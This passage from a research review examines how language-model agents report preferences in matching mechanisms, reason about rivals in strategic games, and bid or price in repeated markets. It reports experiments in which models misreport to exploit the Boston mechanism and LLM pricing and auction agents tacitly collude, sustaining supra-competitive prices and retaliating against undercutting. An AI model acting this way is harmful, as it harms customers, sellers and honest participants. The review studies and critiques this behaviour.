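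The two forms of deferred acceptance offer the best comparison with people, because Hoshino and colleagues took the instructions and preference profiles for them from an experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten. The percentages for these two are averages over two of the shared profiles. The other human figures come from experiments with different instructions, so small differences mean little.

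People were more truthful under the efficiency-adjusted rule than under ordinary deferred acceptance, even though only ordinary deferred acceptance guarantees that honesty is the best strategy. The models were more truthful under ordinary deferred acceptance, as theory would suggest. Hoshino and colleagues had also expected the models to be less truthful than people under the efficiency-adjusted rule, but that prediction was wrong.

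The paper's appendix prints the same procedure for both forms of deferred acceptance, which leaves out the actual description of ordinary deferred acceptance and makes the comparison harder to check. This is probably a printing mistake, because agents given identical instructions should have produced similar lists, but truth-telling rates differed significantly between the two forms in nearly every condition.

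Even when each agent is usually truthful, a market may still include a misreport. If each of five agents is truthful 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five are truthful only 77% of the time. Many mistakes do no harm, though; for example, an agent that gets its first choice loses nothing by swapping its fourth and fifth choices in its reported ranking.

Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every condition. When the agents negotiated in conversation with randomly assigned partners, they never reached stable results in more than 60% of trials. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better, reaching stable results in 99% or 100% of trials in three conditions, but their success depended heavily on the preferences.

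The 100 repetitions show how much a model's answer varies in the same market, but not how the model would behave in new ones. Five profiles are a small sample of possible markets.

### Profitable lies under Boston

After the planned analysis, Hoshino and colleagues explored whether misreporting had helped agents by comparing each agent's result with what it would have received if everyone had been truthful. Under the Boston mechanism, agents that misreported often did better than this baseline. The researchers single out agent 5 in the third profile and agents 1 and 4 in the fifth.

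These three agents had good reason to lie, given the preferences printed in the paper. The table gives the best outcome each could get if the other four reported truthfully.

| Agent | Result if truthful | Best lie | Result of the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 3, agent 5 | Fifth choice | List fourth choice first | Fourth choice |
| Profile 5, agent 1 | Fourth choice | List third choice first | Third choice |
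| Profile 5, agent 4 | Fifth choice | List second choice first | Second choice |

All the other agents in these two profiles would get their first choice if everyone were truthful, so they would have no reason to be the first to lie. The successful misreports included exactly the three agents with something to gain, which suggests that the models understood the incentive.

Agent 5's best lie is to list its fourth choice first. To find it, the agent has to notice that listing its second or third choice first would fail, because another applicant has higher priority at each. Only 24 of the 120 possible lists would work, so an agent that submitted a random list would succeed one time in five.

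It gains by displacing agent 3, which drops from its first choice to its last. Agent 3 then has a reason to lie too, and its best reply displaces someone else. If the agents kept adjusting until none could gain, nobody would get a first choice, and the average placement would worsen from 1.8 to 3.8. These misreports are manipulation in the strict sense, and they fit the exploitation view, on which capable agents will use what the rules allow. In a real admissions system, families who were honest, or whose agents were less capable, would get worse placements.

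The researchers measure success by comparing an agent's result with what it would get if everyone were truthful. They should instead compare it with what the agent would have received by telling the truth against the same opponents. In the three-student market, suppose student 1 lies and takes B. If student 3 also changes its list and gets C, the measure counts this as a loss, even though student 3 would have got C with a truthful list. The measure can likewise count a lie as a success when the gain came from another agent's mistake. Two of the three agents in the table would also get their last choice if everyone were truthful, so they couldn't do worse by lying, provided they ranked every option.

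A better test would hold the other lists fixed and try every list the agent could have submitted. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test of this kind for voting, where lying can sometimes help a voter. A classic theorem shows that, unless one voter dictates the result, every deterministic rule under which any of three or more candidates can win can be manipulated in some election.

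Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' benchmark has 600 elections with five voters and three to five candidates. In half of them, the model can get a better winner by voting untruthfully. A program tries every possible ballot to find which lies would work and which would work best. Voting at random produces a lie that helps in 22% of the elections where one exists, and misreports in 93% of those where no lie can help. A model's success rate therefore has to be judged against both figures. The researchers have published the design and these baselines, but no results for language models.

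### Misreports that theory does not predict

The misreports under top trading cycles are harder to explain. Gemini was generally less truthful under this strategy-proof rule than under the efficiency-adjusted one, which is not strategy-proof. GPT-5.2 usually did the opposite, but in most conditions it too was less truthful under top trading cycles than under ordinary deferred acceptance.

Some of these lies may have been harmless, because other lists can get an agent an equally good result as the true one. An agent that can see everyone's preferences may know that the order of its last few choices won't matter. The truth-telling rate counts any change in that order as a lie, because it requires the reported list to match the true one exactly.

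But some misreports did harm. If every agent is truthful, top trading cycles always produces an efficient result, in which no agent submitting a list could do better without another doing worse. In some labour-market conditions, fewer than half the results were efficient.

Playing safe could cause this. In the altered three-student market, student 3 has first claim to A and student 1 has first claim to B. If each lists that school first, each gets it immediately and they never swap. Neither could improve the result by reporting truthfully alone, but if both did, both would get their first choice. The experiment's fourth profile contains a similar trade, in which two agents could each move from their fourth choice to their first. An agent that had learned from the Boston mechanism to secure a safe place early would miss that trade.

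The complexity of the procedure probably accounts for many of the errors. Truth-telling was almost perfect under random serial dictatorship, where the agent only has to imagine choosing when its turn comes. It was less common under the efficiency-adjusted rule. In most conditions where no agent could gain by lying, agents still misreported more under that rule than under ordinary deferred acceptance, and those misreports could not have helped them. When the efficiency-adjusted rule did allow an agent to gain by misreporting, its misreports often left it worse off. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models either misunderstood the procedure or looked for an advantage that wasn't there, but their data can't show which.

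GPT-5.2's truthfulness also depended on the story used to describe the market. It was less truthful in the labour market version than in the school and nursery versions under both forms of deferred acceptance and under top trading cycles, although the rules and preferences were the same. Across the whole experiment, Hoshino and colleagues report average truth-telling of 58% in the labour market and 62% in the other two. These averages are too low to fit the rates for the individual rules, so they may include the negotiation markets, where nobody submits a list. This makes the size of the difference less informative than its direction.

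These results favour the uneven-competence view over convergence. A model that fully understood strategy-proofness would report truthfully under top trading cycles, and would be equally truthful whether it was ranking employers or nurseries. Memory may have helped with some rules, since the models sometimes named a mechanism or its dominant strategy in their written reasoning without any hint from the prompt. But top trading cycles is also a textbook rule, so the models may have learned the answer in training and failed to recognise the rule from its description.

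### The missing test of reasoning

Hoshino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning effort set to "none". They list no thinking setting for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can also reason before answering, so it presumably ran on Google's default. If Gemini was thinking and GPT-5.2 was not, the differences between them could reflect that setting, the developer or something else. They tested neither model at more than one level of effort and didn't compare models of different sizes. The experiment therefore can't show whether reasoning training, extra thinking or scale makes a model more truthful or better at lying.

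A search found no experiments on matching, school choice or voting that vary model size or thinking budget and measure what agents report. The closest evidence is in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (Hosseini, Khanna and Singh, 2025), which asked seven models to work out a stable matching from everyone's preferences. In a real market the system does this, and an agent that reports truthfully never has to.

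The two models without reasoning training failed even with ten agents on each side. The reasoning models solved most of these small markets but did much worse as the markets grew. With fifty agents on each side and independent random preferences, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 8% of the markets and the other models solved none. Giving the models step-by-step instructions for deferred acceptance made little difference.

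Even a low error rate can make a mistake likely in a long procedure. When preferences are random, deferred acceptance takes an average of up to about 29 applications with ten agents on each side, and up to about 225 with fifty. A model that handled each application correctly 99% of the time would finish without a mistake about 75% of the time in the smaller market and 10% of the time in the larger one.

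Model size was a poor predictor of success. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter QwQ did far better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. But the two models had different developers and training, so this comparison, like the auction studies, doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The calculation that Hosseini and colleagues tested matters much more for lying than for telling the truth. Under deferred acceptance, an agent can report its true preferences without predicting anything. To exploit the Boston mechanism, it has to work out who will apply where and which applicants it can beat. More thinking should therefore change little under deferred acceptance and make successful lies more common under Boston. Under top trading cycles, more thinking could help an agent see that playing safe is pointless, or lead it to keep looking for a trick.

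Researchers could test these predictions by rerunning Hoshino and colleagues' markets with several reasoning settings and scoring each list against every alternative. The voting benchmark could do the same for elections, but it would need a higher limit than the 256 tokens per response that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues plan to allow. The small reasoning models in the bid-menu experiment needed more than that just to compare five or seven bids.

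## Predicting what other participants will do

Participants in a strategy-proof mechanism don't need to predict what others will do, so truthful play there doesn't show that a model can make such predictions. In a first-price auction, bidders do need to predict their rivals' bids. They also need to in an all-pay auction, where a bidder that underestimates a rival loses and still pays its bid. When the same participants meet every week, each also has to predict how its current actions will affect what the others do the next week.

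The first-price auction with uniform values is a poor test of how well a model predicts other bidders, because bidders at reasoning level 1 and above all make the same bid. Researchers need games in which each extra step of reasoning leads to a different choice.

### The 11–20 game

Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many dollars. A player who names exactly one less than the opponent receives an extra $20.

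Naming 20 guarantees $20 and takes no thought about the opponent, so it counts as level 0. A level-1 player expects the opponent to name 20 and names 19, for $39. A level-2 player expects 19 and names 18, for $38. The pattern continues down to 11, at level 9.

Reasoning further helps only if the player ends up exactly one step ahead of the opponent. Against an opponent who names 19, choosing 18 earns $38, but choosing 17 earns only $17, less than the thoughtless choice of 20 would.

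No pair of fixed numbers is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always gain by switching. In equilibrium, both players randomise, naming 15 and 16 with probability 25% each, 17 with 20%, 18 with 15%, 19 with 10% and 20 with 5%. A player earns $20 on average from any of these numbers, the same amount that naming 20 guarantees.

Earning more than $20 requires a good forecast. Suppose 40% of opponents name 17, 40% name 18, and the rest split evenly between 19 and 20. Naming 17 then earns $25 on average, while the equilibrium mixture earns about $20.85.

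### Estimated depth in older models

The best-known comparison of standard and reasoning models on such games is *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025), which first circulated in 2024 and is now mostly of historical interest. Kader and Lee tested three models of each kind, with 100 independent responses per game. They used the 11–20 game, the beauty contest (players guess two thirds of the group's average) and a two-player guessing game in which each player has a different multiplier and range.

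They summarised each set of answers as an average number of reasoning steps. They estimated this average with a variant of level-k in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all lower levels, not only the level directly below.

| Player | Beauty contest, two thirds | Beauty contest, four thirds | Guessing game | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | not run | 0.91 |
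| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Reasoning models usually scored higher, and o1-preview scored highest among the models in every column. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, scored above Gemini's reasoning model in the ordinary beauty contest, so the claim in the paper's introduction that strategic reasoning was virtually absent from standard models is too strong. The models also differ in age and developer.

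The human figures are also uneven. An estimate of zero steps of reasoning in the ordinary beauty contest is hard to reconcile with people's first guesses, which cluster near 37, whereas a naive player would guess 50.

The second column is the most useful for the uneven-competence view. When the target is four thirds of the average, each step of reasoning moves the guess up, from 50 to 67 to 89 and then the limit of 100. Five of the six models showed no measurable steps of this reasoning. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had learned the downward direction along with the method, because the guesses in published examples nearly always move down. But people also struggled with this version, so memory is only one possible explanation.

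In the 11–20 game, people beat every model on this measure. All six models had correctly answered questions about the best reply to a given number, so they could do the arithmetic, but they were poor at guessing which number the other player would choose. Using larger models probably would not have fixed this, since *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) found that larger models were not necessarily more human-like than smaller ones in this game.

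### Told an opponent's depth, or left to infer it

A low estimated depth can mean that a model can't take more steps of reasoning or that it expects its opponent to take few. For example, naming 19 is the best choice if the opponent will name 20.

To tell these apart, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gave four models opponents fixed at levels 0 to 9, so that the right reply takes between one and ten steps. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning switched on where the model supports it.

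They also changed the games so that remembered answers would fail. In their version of the 11–20 game, the numbers run from 50 to 70, and the bonus is 24 for naming two less than the opponent but only 8 for naming one less, so the ladder goes 70, 68, 66 and so on. A version for five players in a ring has a ladder of 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, so a model that just keeps subtracting three gets it wrong.

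The third game is an all-pay auction. In a simple version, two bidders compete for a prize worth 12, bids are whole numbers, and only a strictly higher bid wins. A naive rival bids 0, so a bid of 1 is enough to win. Against a rival who bids 1, the best bid is 2, and the bids climb from there. In the fourth game, two players each claim part of 20. If the claims total 20 or less, both players get what they claimed. If they total more, the player with the lower claim gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing.

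In one condition, the prompt gave the opponent's depth of reasoning. In the other, the model could only look up 30 of the opponent's past choices, which included some random variation. The table shows how often the models chose the action at exactly the right level, as a range across the four models.

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Inferring it from past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
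| Ring of five | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Claims on 20 | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

The first column is good evidence that current models can work through successive best replies in unfamiliar games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in every row. Its individual best replies were correct, but it tended to stop one step short once the target passed level 4. That mistake would be expensive in the simple all-pay auction. Against a rival who bids 5, a bid of 6 earns 6, a bid of 7 earns 5, and a bid of 5 loses 5.

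Part of the apparent collapse in the second column comes from the scoring, though Zhang and Sarkar read it as a real one. They generated the past choices with a formula in which the opponent usually makes its best choice but sometimes makes another, more often when the other's payoff is nearly as high. In the modified 11–20 game, the bonus makes 68 far better than any other number for a level-1 opponent, so the formula has it name 68 about 96% of the time. In the claims game, neighbouring claims earn almost as much as the best one, so a level-1 opponent makes its best claim of 19 only about 41% of the time and otherwise usually claims a little less.

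The scoring still counts only 18 as correct, which is the best reply if the opponent is certain to choose 19. Against the opponent's actual choices, 18 earns about 5.9 on average and 15 earns about 10.5, so a model that replied sensibly to the record of those choices would score zero.

The same thing happens at the bottom of the modified 11–20 ladder. A level-9 opponent's best number is 52, so the scoring treats 50 as the correct answer. The models identified this opponent almost exactly but named 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to the level-0 default. However, 70 was the better choice. Naming 50 instead gives up a certain 20 for a chance at 24, which is worthwhile only if the opponent names 52 more than five times in six, and under the formula it does so about 76% of the time.

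The same problem probably affects the all-pay scores, because overbidding by one costs the opponent only one, so its past bids are spread out. Between 77.5% and 89.5% of the models' all-pay choices were within one level of the target.

Some of the mistakes seem real. Against opponents who didn't reason at all, the models stated the right forecast but then chose an action several steps past the best reply to it. They were more accurate when their written reasoning considered what the opponent expected them to do, though those trials may have been easier. A fairer test would score each choice by what it earns against the opponent's full range of behaviour.

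### Revising a forecast during play

Past choices are useful to a model only if it changes its behaviour in response to them. Teo found little sign that models in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, do this. He concludes that they are static level-k players, which keep the depth of reasoning they start with.

The evidence comes mainly from ten rounds of the public goods game. People start by contributing about half of what they have and then cut back as they see others free-riding. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, so the description of the game did affect them. But when the prompt announced the last round, they carried on as before, even though nobody could respond afterwards.

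Teo also concludes that a model's size determines its depth of reasoning. But size had no statistically clear effect on opening contributions in the public goods game.

These are older models without reasoning training, and the finding may not carry over to newer ones. Teo acknowledges that Affonso's much broader benchmark found that models do stop cooperating in the last round of a finite game. Kader and Lee found that models also adjusted their play in repeated beauty contests. When each model played ten rounds against copies of itself and learned the average after each one, all but Gemini 1.5 Flash got close to equilibrium, and the reasoning models got there sooner. With this feedback, models could even handle the four-thirds version, which nearly all of them had failed in a single round.

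In the beauty contest, a model can improve by moving its guess towards the last winning number, without working out why the others chose as they did. To improve in the public goods game, it has to infer the other players' intentions from feedback that doesn't show them directly.

### A theorem about agents that learn

Even if agents find it hard to predict what others will do in a single round, they might eventually reach equilibrium if they keep learning about one another. Kang (2026) proves a result of this kind in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, for a fixed group of agents who play the same game forever and see every action. The theorem rests on two main assumptions.

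1. *Learning.* Each agent starts with probabilities for the strategies its opponents might be using and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The agent must not have ruled out in advance anything that actually happens.
2. *Responding.* An agent may play badly at first. From some point on, its plan has to be nearly the best reply to its own forecast, at least in the situations that play actually reaches.

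Kang also excludes a class of games, with rock-paper-scissors as an example, in which learning about opponents and playing well against them can conflict.

By a classical result, an agent that hasn't ruled out how the others actually play learns to forecast their future play accurately. A near-best reply to an accurate forecast is also a near-best reply to the real opponents. Once this holds for every agent, none can gain much by deviating, so with probability one, play eventually stays arbitrarily close to an approximate equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game.

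Language models choose their words partly at random, so Kang doesn't assume that they calculate an exact best reply. His agents draw one hypothesis about the opponent from their current beliefs and reply to that. As a share of the payoff range, the resulting loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. An agent that gives 70% to one hypothesis and 30% to another could lose up to 42% of the range. At 99% and 1%, the limit is about 2%. For the loss to vanish, Kang assumes that the agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes the opponent's real one, and that play reveals any difference between them that affects the reply.

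He tested the idea by having Qwen 3.5-27B play five games against copies of itself, running each game 20 times for 200 rounds. The table shows how often play in the last rounds matched any equilibrium action, and how often it followed a particular cooperative pattern that the prompt had described.

| Method | Any equilibrium action | Described pattern | Described pattern, payoffs unknown at the start |
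|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 100% in four games, 0% in the fifth | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the next move, then act | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Infer a strategy, then compare long-term plans | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The test in the first column is lenient because repeated play of the one-shot equilibrium is enough to pass. A model with its reasoning switched off passed in four of the five games.

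The result in the last row is impressive but depends on a good deal of help. The prompt listed possible strategies and encouraged each agent to expect the cooperative one. The procedure then simulated how each of the agent's options would play out and picked the best. The experiment shows that a model can carry out a long-term plan within such a system, but not that an ordinary agent would build the system for itself or recognise a strategy that wasn't on the list.

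### Which auctions fit the assumptions

The theorem does not cover one-shot auctions. A bidder that meets its rivals only once has no past play to learn from, so it has to rely on general knowledge of how such bidders behave, and it would need to be right the first time.

Kang's theorem allows for opponents that adapt, because he defines a strategy as a complete rule for responding to every possible history. A rival that raises its bids after each loss is still following one fixed rule. But if the rival's operator replaces its model after round 50, the rule changes, and beliefs that had become nearly certain may now be wrong. Several models in Bazaar failed to recover from a similar change in what customers wanted. The theorem also gives no limit on how long learning takes, so a market that changes suppliers or models every few months might never reach the stage it describes.

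Kang's theorem assumes that agents see everyone's actions, but many sealed-bid auctions publish only the winning price. He extends the result to agents who learn their own payoffs from noisy private results. This extension requires the average payoff from each combination of actions to stay the same, but a bidder's value usually changes from one item to the next.

The best fit would be a small, stable group of suppliers bidding for near-identical contracts with all bids made public. Those suppliers could also learn to keep prices high together, since the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach.

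### The cost of playing equilibrium against others who don't

In the beauty contest, language models tend to guess closer to equilibrium than people do. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) compared people with five models, which HSE University says included ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. According to Teo's summary, the models guessed around 18 and people around 37. However, *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* put its agents at levels 0 to 1, below people.

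If a large group of people guesses 37 on average, the target is two-thirds of that, or about 25. A guess of 18 sounds more sophisticated than 37 but still misses by 7, and the equilibrium guess of zero misses by 25. A model that moved from 18 to zero would be closer to equilibrium but further from the target.

The same models also failed in the two-player version, where they didn't need to predict the other player's guess because the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 30, for example, the target is about 16.7, and 20 is closer. A guess of zero therefore can't lose, but the models didn't use this dominant strategy. In Kader and Lee's experiment, however, o1-preview played the two-player version almost perfectly.

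A bidder who plays the equilibrium strategy in an all-pay auction can lose money. Suppose two bidders both value a prize at 12 and can bid any amount. In equilibrium, each picks a bid at random between 0 and 12, with every amount equally likely. A bid of b then wins with probability b/12, so its expected payoff is 12 × b/12 − b = 0, and neither bidder can do better by bidding differently.

If the rival always bids the same amount, r, the equilibrium bidder wins with probability 1 − r/12 and pays 6 on average, so it earns 6 − r on average. A bidder who forecast r could bid slightly more and earn almost 12 − r.

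| Rival's usual bid | Equilibrium play earns | A correct forecast earns almost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | −2 | 4 |
| 10 | −4 | 2 |

Equilibrium play is risky here, and another choice would earn more. If a rival bids 8 or more, the bidder would do better not to take part. Equilibrium play would still get a perfect score on a measure based on distance from equilibrium.

The argument for playing equilibrium is that rivals can't exploit it. If a bidder always offers slightly more than 4, a rival will soon offer 5. This protection is useful when rivals are watching and able to adjust, but otherwise the client gives up potential profit for no benefit.

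Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran tournaments in a game where success depends almost entirely on predicting what the other entrants will do. Each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever made more trips to a state won it. Every entry played every other entry once. The winning entry in the first tournament assigned 13 to 21 trips to each of five states and only 3 to 5 to each of the other four, which beats an even split of about 11 trips per state by five states to four.

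People took all of the top ten places in each of the three tournaments, including one with equal numbers of human and model entries. The models mostly submitted simple, stereotyped allocations. Deeper reasoning helped only when its depth suited the other entries, and entries that reasoned further had no clear advantage over simple ones. Comparing only the top ten favors people, though, because more than 200 volunteers will produce a wider spread of ideas than a few models sampled many times, and a wider spread puts more entries at both ends of the ranking.

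The human entrants barely changed their strategies when the models joined, but people do seem to adjust in the beauty contest. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, and that those who could solve the two-player version accounted for a disproportionate share of the change. A model that had learned from older experiments to predict guesses of 37 would therefore guess too high against people who know they are playing against models.

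## Collusion and free-riding within the rules

When the same bidders meet every week, there is no longer a single game-theoretic answer for how they should bid. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) summarises the folk theorem, which says that if players are patient enough, repeated play can support almost any average payoff in equilibrium. Some of these equilibria have bids so low that the seller earns almost nothing. As in other games with several equilibria, theory alone doesn't determine which one the players will reach. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about pricing agents. A model that moves closer to game theory in a repeated auction may therefore compete harder or collude more reliably.

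### When low bids can last

Suppose n bidders all value an item at 1, and all know it. They bid in a first-price auction every week, and a lottery settles ties. In a single auction, competition pushes the bids up to 1 and nobody gains. But if they all bid 0 every week, each wins one week in n on average, which is worth 1/n a week.

Any bidder can break this arrangement by bidding a cent, which guarantees that it wins and gains almost 1. The others see the winning bid and bid 1 in every later auction, so the bidder that broke the arrangement never profits again.

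Its choice depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a gain of 1 next week is worth today. It can also stand for the chance that there will be another auction. Sharing forever is worth

(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / (n(1 − δ)).

A bidder who breaks the collusive agreement gets 1. Sharing is worth at least as much when the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two bidders, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty.

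The condition does not determine how low the bids will be. If everyone bids 0.6, the weekly share falls to 0.4/n and the gain from deviating falls to 0.4, so the required patience stays the same. For two bidders with a discount factor of 0.9, any common bid from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium outcome.

The arrangement also works only if the other bidders notice when someone bids higher to break it. If they notice with probability ρ, the required discount factor rises to (n − 1)/(n − 1 + ρ). When bidders miss half of all deviations, the required discount factor is 0.67 for two bidders and 0.89 for five. Sharing would be harder still if values changed from week to week, because a bidder with an unusually high value has more to gain by taking the item.

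### From learning algorithms to language models

Simple algorithms can reach low bids without using language. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) studied repeated first-price auctions between bidders that used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns over time. The bidders settled on bids of about 0.3 on average, although they would have earned more if both had bid 0.05. Against a rival that bids at random, a bid of 0.5 wins half the time, while a bid of 0.05 wins one time in twenty. The two algorithms are therefore unlikely to bid 0.05 together often enough to learn that doing so earns more.

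Language models start with some knowledge of markets. In *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (2023), two GPT-4 agents competed on price for over 800 rounds without communicating. The competitive price was 6, and a cartel would have charged 8. The agents tried prices in that range, undercut each other a few times and settled at about 7.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the best-known experiments. Each firm's agent sees every price and its own sales, but doesn't know the demand function. Its instructions are to maximise long-term profit, and they never mention coordination or retaliation. Although the agents can't exchange messages, pairs of them quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

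Small changes in the prompt's wording affected profits. One prompt repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that lowering the price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war helped keep prices up. They rewound a run, replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. Prices rose substantially. In ordinary play, the agents answered a rival's low price with low prices of their own for several periods, a response that weakened over time. This is a milder version of the punishment in the auction example, where the others bid 1 forever.

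Fish and colleagues found similar results in first-price auctions. Their pricing results also held with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, so greater capability evidently didn't eliminate the behaviour.

### Tacit collusion in Dutch auctions

*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* (Tolety, NeurIPS 2025) tested language models in repeated Dutch auctions. The models decided when to accept a platform's posted payout, again without communicating.

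The incentives mirror those in the low-bid example. Suppose a delivery would cost any of five couriers $10 to make, and the platform raises its offer until someone accepts, up to a limit of $20. Competing couriers would accept just above $10. If they all wait for $20 and a lottery picks one, each has a one-in-five chance of gaining $10. A courier that accepts at $19.99 gains almost the full $10, but only once. If the others respond by competing in every later round, waiting is worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least 0.8.

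Tolety's model of the auction gives an exact threshold above which collusion can last. In the simulations, small groups of bidders obtained prices above the competitive level and larger groups returned to competing, as the model predicts. Some bidders coordinated on an obvious moment to accept, and others followed patient strategies that matched the incentives.

*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* concludes that changing the structure of a market can be more effective than limiting the agents' capability. If that is right, a platform would gain more by attracting extra bidders than by requiring less capable ones. But the abstract doesn't include model names or price figures, so readers can't use it to compare the size of the two effects.

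### How patience and the number of rivals affect prices

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more complete numbers, but for a pricing game rather than an auction. Its main agent is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. In most conditions, the prompt gave the agents a discount factor of 0.95.

The most informative comparison changes only the discount factor. Two patient agents charged $1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. Two agents with a discount factor of zero, which should optimize only for the current round, charged $1.47, so the patient agents' high price is unlikely to be a simple miscalculation. When one agent was patient and the other impatient, they charged 10% above the competitive price. When both were patient but one couldn't see its rival's past prices, they charged 7% above it, which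 fits the theory's prediction that collusion is harder when agents can miss a rival's deviations.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers, and report that sustained collusion did not emerge with five. But their percentages compare every group with the two-seller competitive price of $1.47, and the competitive price should be lower with more sellers. The last two columns below instead use a separate competitive price for each group size, assuming the other demand settings stayed the same.

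| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

The assumption looks reasonable, because a single owner of three such firms would charge exactly $2.00 under those settings. If it holds, even the lowest of the five sellers' prices was still well above the competitive price after 1,000 rounds, although the sellers never settled on a common price. Adding rivals therefore weakened collusion but may not have ended it.

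The decline probably happened because the five sellers had trouble finding a price they would all accept. Lack of patience doesn't explain it, since five sellers under the same settings could sustain the monopoly price with a discount factor of roughly 0.6, and the prompt set it at 0.95. That threshold doesn't account for the difficulty of coordinating on a price.

### Model size, interfaces and messages

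Differences in size did little to prevent collusion. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle. The smaller model followed the larger one. The experiment doesn't show whether two large models collude more than two small ones.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, makes the strongest claim about reasoning. It reports that in earlier work, models weaker than GPT-4 had difficulty colluding, and GPT-4 colluded only with a scratchpad to keep plans between rounds. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 colluded without one. Two copies that started near the competitive price of $1.47 averaged $1.67 over 300 rounds and gained 44% of the extra profit that a perfect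 cartel would make. Larger versions behaved similarly.

However, the same small model sometimes set high prices that no cartel would want. When the prompt described the task in mathematical symbols, without words such as "price" and "profit", the average price was $2.83, far above the monopoly price of $1.93, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. When the prompt included an instruction to avoid collusion, the price rose to $1.90 and profits fell, so both customers and sellers were worse off. Some of the model's high prices are clearly mistakes, so without a control such as Keppo and colleagues' impatient agents, it is difficult to tell how much of the increase to $1.67 was collusion.

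More capable models respond better to instructions not to collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that such prompts worked better on GPT-5.4, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to them too. According to the exploitation view, capable agents take profitable opportunities unless something stops them, and in these tests a plain instruction seems to have partly stopped them.

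The information a model receives and the way it sets prices may matter as much as the model itself. Bichler and colleagues used a market in which the seller with the lowest price takes all the demand, much like a first-price auction in which suppliers compete for a contract. Agents that saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could sustain high prices. When both agents instead saw a summary of past results and chose probabilities for different prices, which then applied for the next 25 rounds, they moved towards the competitive price.

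When Bichler and colleagues mixed interfaces, some pairs never settled on one price. One agent would set a high price, and its rival would learn to charge slightly less and take the sales. The first agent would then cut its price for a while to win some demand before raising it again. Both agents could keep their prices above cost this way.

High prices don't require reasoning, either. Bichler and colleagues ran a simple statistical rule called UCB, which favours prices that could still turn out well given past results. Two sellers using it kept prices near the maximum. Most of the other standard learning algorithms ended up competing, though often only after hundreds of thousands of rounds.

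In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, and pressure to earn more profit increased it. Sellers running Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers more often than those running GPT-4.1, but the models come from different developers, so this difference isn't evidence about the effect of reasoning training.

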